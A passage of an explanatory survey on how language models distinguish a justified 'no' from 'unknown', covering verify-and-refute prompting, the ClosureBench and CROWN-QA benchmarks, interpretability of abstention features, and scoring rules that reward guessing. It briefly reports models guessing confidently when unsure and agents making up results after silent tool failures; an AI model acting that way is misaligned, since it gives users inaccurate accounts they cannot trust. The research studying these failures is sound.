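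Four values may also be too few when computers report to other computers. Suppose four computers each send a fifth a different value for the same claim: True, False, Both and None. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains that reducing these reports to Both would lose information, and that distinguishing every possible set of reports requires 16 values. A clinic would probably do better to store the reports with their sources and dates, since the doctor needs those to settle the conflict.

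### Asking a language model to verify and to refute

A program can prompt a language model separately about each side of a claim, although the model has no separate entries for and against it. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, uses one prompt to check whether the model can verify a proposed answer and another to check whether it can refute it. The program runs each prompt repeatedly, takes a majority vote for each, and combines the two results into one of Belnap's four values. It accepts the answer if the model can only verify it, rejects it if the model can only refute it, and abstains if the model can do both or neither.

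They tested six models on 400 items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the proposed answers were correct. For comparison, the models also judged each answer as simply true or false. They scored each method by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, and counted only the items on which the method did not abstain.

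| Items and models | Single true-or-false judgment | Verify and refute | Answer rate of verify and refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The score rose by about 6 points on average, while with the single judgment the models answered everything. Asking both questions used about twice as many tokens and took 2.5 to 3 times as long. All six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

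We would expect any method that abstains on the harder items to show some improvement. A rough calculation suggests that this method did abstain on the harder ones. The calculation treats macro-F1 as accuracy, since the two are usually close on a balanced test. If the larger models' single judgments on SimpleQA were as accurate as verify-and-refute on the items it answered, they were right on only about 55% of the items it abstained on, little better than chance.

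Allen and colleagues write that their method goes beyond abstaining below a confidence threshold, but their experiment doesn't test this. It compares a method that abstains on 40% to 50% of the items with one that never abstains. A fair comparison would have the same models state their confidence in each single judgment, abstain on the least confident 42% or so, and use as many tokens as the paper's method. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a threshold would have gained 3 points or 12.

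They argue against thresholds on the grounds that models' confidence scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold only requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones. If every score were 20 points too high, a threshold 20 points higher would select the same answers. A threshold can also be set to give any answer rate, whereas the rate from the two questions depends on the model's replies.

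The better argument for the method is that it gives a reason for abstaining, which a single confidence score does not. Conflicts, where a model both verified and refuted a proposed answer, made up about 30% of the answers. Gaps, where a model could do neither, made up 11% for the larger models and 20% for the smaller ones. If these labels are accurate, a program could look up documents when it finds a gap and ask a person to compare the evidence when it finds a conflict.

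The labels may be unreliable, though. In a breakdown of the SimpleQA results, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers (a conflict) and almost never did neither (a gap). On the same questions, the Claude models produced 20% conflicts and 30% gaps. This difference may reflect how readily each model goes along with a request as much as what it has learned. One of the longer refutation prompts includes the instruction to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". A compliant model could argue for an answer and then against it without having learned any conflicting evidence.

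Some labels were also wrong, or at least surprising. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, so the program recorded a gap. Allen and colleagues attribute this to real medical ambiguity, because low doses protect the heart in some patients but carry a risk of bleeding in others. Evidence on both sides ought to count as a conflict, not a gap. A useful test would be to add relevant documents to the prompt and check whether the gaps turn into definite answers while the conflicts remain.

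In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models for separate scores for truth, falsity and indeterminacy, each from 0 to 1. In 66 of 100 replies, the scores added up to more than 1. They present this as a richer picture of uncertainty than probabilities allow, but the evidence is weak. They state that half of all random triples would add up to more than 1, but the correct share is five sixths, so the models' scores exceeded 1 less often than random numbers would. The average indeterminacy score was also the same, 0.865, for a paradox ("This sentence is false") and for a fact nobody can know (whether the number of stars is even).

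Conflicts are easier to interpret when the two sides come from different sources. Allen and colleagues also built a knowledge base of 228 statements about medicines, including deliberately false rules, such as one that benzodiazepines are not addictive. Their reasoning program derived 712 further statements and had GPT-4o try to verify and refute each one. It found 92 conflicts between the knowledge base and the model, including all 25 statements that a particular opioid was not addictive. Despite these conflicts, the program could keep reasoning about the other drugs, and the run took less than 13 minutes. The errors were planted and well known, so the result doesn't show how many subtle errors the method would find. But a pharmacist who sees such a conflict knows that one side came from a rule and the other from the model, and can look up the rule.

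## Can language models tell a justified no from unknown?

Chatbots often answer from a source in the prompt, such as a database record, an uploaded document or a page of search results. If the source doesn't mention the fact asked about, "no" is justified only if the source is complete for that question, as Ben's allergy list was. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown", as it was for his medication list.

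A model can fail to tell a justified no from unknown even when the prompt states the rule and names the complete lists. When the prompt doesn't name them, the model can also misjudge which lists are complete. ClosureBench (2026) covers the first problem by stating the rule and the complete relations in every prompt, while CROWN-QA (2026) mostly leaves the model to infer from a source's description whether the source is complete.

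### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Older tests of reasoning did not require models to tell a justified no from unknown. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained language models to answer true-or-false questions about short lists of facts and rules in English. In one example, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. Their dataset, RuleTaker, labels "Bob is kind" as false because nothing shows that Bob is young. Every question follows this closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be proved as false, so "unknown" is never a possible answer. The trained models were right about 99% of the time.

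*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) offered the data in two versions, one under the closed-world assumption and one under the open-world assumption, which allowed "unknown" as a third answer. Its models scored at least 99.6% on both. But each version used only one assumption, so a model could learn from its training examples what a missing fact meant. The experiments did not test whether a model could switch assumptions when told to.

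### ClosureBench: the prompt states the rule

ClosureBench, released in November 2026, tests whether language models can tell a justified no from unknown. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios about matters such as software deployment, hospital access and library services. Each scenario appears three times, under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, which makes 960 questions. The three versions share the same facts, rules and question, and differ only in their instructions about missing facts.

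In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F has passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval, but nothing in the prompt mentions approval. The model has to decide whether Service F may go live:

| Relations that the prompt declares complete | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | unknown |
| All | false |
| "Has approval" and "may go live" | false |

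The prompt also explains how to treat a fact missing from a complete relation, so the model doesn't have to know the convention.

In 192 core scenarios, the right answer depends on the instructions. In the other 128, the facts prove or deny the claim outright, so the answer is the same under all three sets of instructions. These controls make overall accuracy a poor guide. A program that ignored the instructions and answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would get all 384 control questions right, along with 192 open-world questions and the 96 local questions in which the relation isn't complete, for a total of 672 out of 960, or 70%.

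Such a program scores 0% on core switch accuracy, the share of core scenarios in which a model answers all three versions correctly. The program misses every closed-world version.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models with openly available weights or low-cost access. The last two columns cover the core questions under local closure:

| Model | All questions | Core switch accuracy | Right when the relation is complete | Right when it is not |
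|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never treated an incomplete relation as complete. Their typical mistake was under-closure, answering "unknown" although the prompt had declared the relation complete. Mistral Medium made about 42 errors per run, about 41 of them on local questions about complete relations. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small made both kinds of mistake.

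Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, nearly solved the test. Its score shows that a language model can follow the rule, and makes it unlikely that unclear questions caused the other models' errors. The study doesn't explain why Maverick did so much better than newer models.

Some other scores are also fragile. The table gives averages over three runs with the models set to be as repeatable as possible. With more randomness in word choice, DeepSeek V4 Pro's core switch accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%.

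### From wrong answers to wrong actions

In a second version of the test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the right action was to deny, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Maverick never did. At the clinic, a system that made this mistake would keep sending a nurse back to ask Ben about penicillin after he had completed the full questionnaire.

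A third version supplied two sources, one complete for certain relations and one partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a partial source as complete in 30% of the relevant cases, though it had never made that mistake when given a single list of complete relations. It treated a complete source as partial in only 5%. A model's tendency toward either mistake can therefore change with the form of the task.

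The last version was a conversation in three turns. No relation was listed as complete at the first turn, all of them were at the second, and only a few were at the third. All six models almost always changed their answer correctly from "unknown" to "false" at the second turn. When the relation in question was still listed at the third turn, the answer should have stayed "false", but Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these conversations, Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%. These models seem to have responded to the list getting shorter without taking into account what was still on it.

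### The pull of an "unknown" option

Offering "unknown" as an answer may cause some of these errors. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 logic questions whose correct answers were all either true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect, because the models used it to express uncertainty.

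Ling and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that models abstain on questions they can solve. When the models were not allowed to abstain, they correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model either knew the answer or guessed, it knew the answer to only about a third of these questions. On the rest, "unknown" accurately described the model's state, though it was still the wrong answer.

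*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes an "unknown" answer as "epistemic" when the model hedges although the premises settle the question. With a genuine unknown, the premises leave the question open. A user who sees only the word "unknown" can't tell the two apart. Asking about the claim and its negation separately provides a partial check. If the answer to one is "true", the answer to the other must be "false", and a model that breaks this pattern is not reasoning reliably about the claim.

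The tendency to choose "unknown" can't fully explain the ClosureBench results, because all three versions of each scenario offered that answer. Mistral Medium almost never chose it wrongly when every relation was complete. It started making errors when it had to check whether a particular relation was on a list.

### CROWN-QA: the model has to judge the source

Min and colleagues released CROWN-QA in August 2026. Its main part is 2,500 pairs of invented cases. The two cases in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which don't include the thing asked about, and differ only in their description of the source.

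For example, one question asks whether a conference published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both cases list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" when they come from its "highlights digest". In half of the pairs, the source in the "unknown" case is complete but too narrow for the question, like the main-track index described earlier.

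Min and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, with seven prompts. The table shows six of them. In each cell, the first number is the over-closure rate, the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no". The second is the under-closure rate, the share of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
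|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, and reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, and choose "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then review the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Describe the question's scope and the source's coverage, then judge | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

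Without the rule, all three models over-closed more often than they under-closed. Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly shift errors from one kind to the other. This was clearest in Qwen. When it was told to review its answers, its over-closure rate fell from 27% to 9%, but its under-closure rate rose from 13% to 42%. The same instruction slightly increased over-closure in Haiku and Gemma.

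But some prompts really improved the results. The rule plus step-by-step reasoning reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku, compared with no rule. For Gemma, it cut over-closure by two thirds and raised under-closure by only four points. The share of pairs in which a model got both cases right rose from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku, and from 23% to 71% for Gemma.

Much of the remaining error comes from one kind of case. The next table covers the pairs that contrast a complete source with a partial one, and gives the share in which each model got both cases right with the rule and step-by-step reasoning:

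| How the text conveys completeness | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it, as in "this is the complete list" | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrases it, as in "the official registry of all" items | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Only names the type of source, as in "master index" or "highlights digest" | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| Mentions a complete source, which may not be the one shown | 33% | 76% | 62% |

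In the third row, the models correctly answered at least 92% of the questions about complete sources, but only 7% to 22% of those about partial ones. They treated each kind of partial source in the test (highlights digests, activity feeds, update bulletins and briefing summaries) as if it were a master index.

The right answers come from the design of the test, and Min and colleagues report no scores for human readers. A careful person might hesitate over the complete cases, since a conference with only three papers would be odd. The partial cases are less open to dispute, because a digest of highlights is by definition a selection, and the prompt required "unknown" for anything partial or unspecified.

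The prompt in the last row of the first table gives some idea of where the judgment fails, because it has the model write down what the question and the source each cover before deciding whether the source is complete for the question. When the result was wrong, the first mistake was in the description of the source 45% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, and in the question's scope about a quarter of the time. These descriptions don't necessarily reflect how a model reached its decision, but they fit the other results. The models had more trouble recognizing a partial source than applying the rule to a source they had described correctly.

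### Conference proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents, half from conference proceedings and half from US drug labels. In one set, the question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection, or the label's opening highlights, which carry a notice that they don't include everything needed to use the drug. The phrase appears in none of the three, but only the whole section justifies a "no".

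With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered at least 95% of the drug-label questions when they saw the whole section, 100% when they saw one subsection, and at least 85% when they saw the highlights.

The proceedings were harder. The question covered two collections of papers, and the model saw all the titles from both, all the titles from one, or a selection from both. All three models usually recognized that one collection was not enough. When shown a selection from both, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. The text only implied that titles were missing, whereas the drug labels' highlights had an explicit notice.

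Qwen also under-closed on the real documents. With the rule but no reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those where it had the full list. On the invented cases, with the same prompt, it had over-closed twice as often as it under-closed.

### Why the benchmarks find opposite errors

Most of the models in ClosureBench answered "no" too rarely, while those in CROWN-QA answered it too often. The difference most likely comes from the prompts. In ClosureBench, a model has to look up a relation on a list and treat a missing fact as false because the instructions require it. A model that overlooks the entry, or doesn't rely on it, defaults to "unknown". In CROWN-QA, the model often gets a list with no plain statement of what is missing from it. People usually assume that a list given in reply to a question is complete, as the traveler did with the airline's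 schedule, and the models appear to do the same.

CROWN-QA's results support half of this explanation. With the same models and prompt, stating completeness instead of hinting at it raised the share of correct pairs from 15% or less to 95% or more. The other half is less certain because the benchmarks have no model in common and differ in more than what they disclose. ClosureBench uses formal rules and three possible answers, while CROWN-QA uses ordinary lists and two. DeepSeek V4 Flash also over-closed in the two-source version of ClosureBench, although the prompt specified which source was complete. Running the same models on the same scenarios, with completeness stated, hinted at or left out, would settle the matter.

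Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well follow a stated rule without trouble, as Maverick does and as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in Bao and colleagues' test of logic programs. There is less evidence on whether stronger models notice that a source is incomplete when they aren't told, which was the harder task for the small models.

### Labeling what a search returns

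These results suggest attaching a statement of completeness to every source that a program puts into a prompt. The CROWN-QA cases that state completeness outright come closest to testing this, and with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered them almost perfectly. The prompt also has to explain what the statement means, because without the rule the models got both cases right in only 45% (Qwen), 38% (Haiku) and 4% (Gemma) of these pairs. The statement has to describe the text the model sees, because when the prompt mentioned a complete source somewhere else, the models often treated the text in front of them as complete.

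Software can supply many such labels automatically. If a program shows a model the twenty best matches from a keyword search, it can label them partial, because the program itself cut the list off at twenty. If it selects every row for Ben from an allergy table that a nurse has marked complete, it can pass that mark along to the model. As with declarations in a knowledge base, a wrong "complete" label is more dangerous than a wrong "partial" one.

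Search engines are a harder case. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that the tools AI agents use usually give no sign when they fail, and that agents treat an empty result as data. It cites work by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error message stopped agents from making up results after an ordinary tool failed. A search engine can't reliably send such a message because it can't detect that it missed the relevant document, so any warning has to rest on a prediction that the results are inadequate. The study also found that the phrasing of the warning affects whether an agent abstains.

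### Leaving the last step to a program

Another option is to give the closure step to a conventional program. The model translates the question and the facts into a formal language, and the program decides what a missing fact means. One version of ProofWriter worked this way in 2020. Its model only derived new facts, and ordinary code returned "false" or "unknown" for anything the model hadn't derived, depending on the assumption in force.

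*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general system in which a model writes a Prolog program and an interpreter runs it. On 400 synthetic questions under a closed-world rule, the system answered every question correctly with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. When the models answered directly, Claude scored 98.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 76.2%. Step-by-step reasoning did almost as well as Prolog, with 100% for Claude and 99.8% for o4-mini, which stood in for GPT-4.1.

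They then chose 200 questions on which the dataset's reading of "not" differs from Prolog's usual one. In the dataset's rules, "not dull" means only that the starting facts don't list the person as dull, even if other rules would show that he is. The prompt explained this, but the reasoning models still scored only 95% and 94%, while the Prolog route scored 100% with Claude and 99% with GPT-4.1. In an example from the larger set, despite the instructions, o4-mini worked out from the rules that Charlie was dull and used that to reject a conclusion, as standard Prolog would.

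The gap is only about ten questions out of 200, and the right answer to all 200 was "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. Because no answer was "unknown", the test shows that a solver can reliably apply an unusual closure rule, but not that the combination can tell "no" from "unknown". ClosureBench would be a natural next test. It includes no solver results, though its scenarios already exist in formal notation and a short program produced the right answers.

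A solver would not fix the main problem in CROWN-QA. The solver's answer depends on a list of complete relations, and if the model writes that list, it still has to judge whether the source is complete. A model that mistakes a highlights digest for a complete index will declare it complete in the program, and the solver will then answer "no" about every paper the digest left out.

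## Can language models detect and admit that they have no answer?

When a model answers from memory, the prompt contains no list that could be complete or incomplete. If a user asks which sport somebody plays, the model must either name a sport or admit that it doesn't know. Prolog can base this choice on whether a search fails, but a language model has no such search. Training may still have given the model an internal signal that serves a similar purpose, though that signal may not affect what the model writes.

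### A default of "can't answer"

The best-known evidence for such a signal comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximates the model's computation using 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced an answer, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

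One question was about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Used as a plain text predictor, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In the chat format, it produced an apology and an explanation that it had no record of him. The trace showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model produced the answer "Basketball".

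Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened these features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

But a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer once the researchers had weakened them enough. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it admitted that it could not name a paper.

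This evidence comes from a few examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most other changes had to be very large to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. But their results agree with work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used a different method to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

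### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a signal in many more cases. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights from five families. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. The researchers listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and computed:

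```
margin = highest score of any other token
         − highest score of a token that begins an abstention
```

A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases. On one question with no answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token.

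The questions came from three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable items. SQuAD 2.0 includes passages that don't contain the answer, and MuSiQue has multi-step questions with a supporting document missing. KUQ has open questions with no definitive answer, and it is the only one of the three that tests a model with no text to consult.

AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average was 0.81, and all 30 combinations of model and benchmark were above chance, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. The models therefore have some information about whether a question is answerable before they generate any text. Even so, the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions,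 ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. They traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network, while those that promote abstaining have most of their effect in the last fifth, where they are often too weak to reverse the result.

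Strengthening the abstaining components by moderate amounts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%. Before this change, the models made both errors at similar rates, so answering too readily was not their only problem.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to decide from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models themselves. Wrong abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. Judging from the reported averages, answers to unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. So the models fail to use some of the information they have, but that information is incomplete, since the classifier got almost one decision in five wrong.

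It is also unclear how much of the signal reflects what a model has learned. The wording alone shows that a question about who will win the World Cup in 2060 is unanswerable. The benchmarks label questions by whether they have an answer, not by whether the model knows it, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### How this differs from a failed search

Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features resemble a default in a logic program. They apply unless something overrides them, just as Tweety flies unless the program can prove that Tweety is abnormal. But Prolog concludes that Tweety is not abnormal only after its search has run out of facts and rules to try. Because the search is exhaustive, Clark could prove that this conclusion follows from the program's completion.

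A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token and doesn't search through a list of everything it has learned, so it can't establish that a fact is missing by reaching the end of the list. Its "known answer" signal may be inactive when the model has learned the fact, or active when it hasn't. Researchers can only measure how often the signal is right, and the result may not hold for other models or kinds of questions.

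SCHOLAR, the geography program from the 1970s, resembles Haiku more closely in some ways. It used the amount it had stored about Guyana's farm products to judge whether it would have a record of rubber if the country produced it. Both systems use familiarity with a subject in place of a complete search for one fact. But SCHOLAR used it to justify a "no", whereas Haiku seems to use it to decide whether to answer at all.

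### Why guessing pays

Language models may guess even when they have some signal that they don't know the answer, because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) made this influential argument, and a revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

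OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* traces hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. The paper points out that a finished chatbot can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

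Most benchmarks discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little. Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's factual questions show the effect. The last column is the score if each wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns:

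| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | -56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | -4.8 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

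```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right exceeds t. For a model that is 80% sure of its answer:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | answer |
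| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = -1.0 | abstain |

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier work, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Their own proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, because the right threshold depends on the situation. A doctor asking about a dose needs a much higher threshold than someone asking about an acronym, where a wrong guess does little harm.

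In another test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when wrong answers lost a point, it raised all four scores, in Grok 4's case from 0.02 to 0.21.

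The experiment shows that accuracy scores favor guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of models' actual guessing those scores cause. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, so a model that follows stated rules would still need to judge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Do models obey a stated scoring rule?

The four models abstained more often when Kalai and colleagues stated higher thresholds. But without the safeguard, all four still answered too often at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

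Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested smaller models more closely. The main set consisted of 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of training. The prompts stated the rule and threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Some also included one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 factual questions:

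| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold barely mattered. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less when the penalty was higher. Someone who tested the extra line at only one threshold might have concluded from the 91% that the models were following the rule.

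If a model follows the rule and its confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, it never answers a question at a threshold of 0.9 that it declined at 0.5. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. With the line, their choices were nearly consistent, but only because they declined almost everything. One version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, although it answered 32% of those correctly when it had to answer.

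The models may have misjudged how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a measure where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about three percentage points.

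A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used answers with known grades to convert its reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer rate was 46%, and 71% of the released answers were right. These figures were 17% and 82% at 0.75, and 4% and 89% at 0.9. This method was clearly better than relying on the models' own abstentions at 0.5, but the difference was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds.

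But the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things, at 0.75 the system scored worse than if it had never answered. These models were all fairly small, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment at least changed their answer rates in the right direction.

### Training models to abstain

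Developers can also train a model to abstain. In an early method, R-Tuning, they find questions the model gets wrong and train it to express uncertainty on them. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favors those that earn the highest reward. TruthRL, for instance, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong one.

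Such training changes how often a model answers, but developers have little control over the resulting rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models with TruthRL, using three different rewards for abstention. By the same reasoning as above, a reward of -0.5 should make a model answer when it is more than 25% sure, a reward of 0 when it is more than 50% sure, and a reward of 0.5 when it is more than 75% sure. These are the answer rates for two of the nine combinations of model and question set:

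| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 74% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 73% | 46% |

In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rate varied by less than five points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where the model answered more often when the reward for abstaining was higher.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training a model only to answer correctly, then having a separate program withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Adjusting the threshold can produce any answer rate without retraining the model. To compare this method fairly with abstention training, they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Of the several confidence measures they tried, the most reliable was a probe, a small classifier trained on graded answers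 to predict mistakes from the model's internal activity.

Answers released with the probe were wrong less often than those from abstention-trained models, by an average of 1.5 percentage points against TruthRL and 8.1 against R-Tuning. The advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL did slightly better on average. Control is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to use a separate threshold.

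They also found that TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model mainly because training had improved its answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a threshold based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning.

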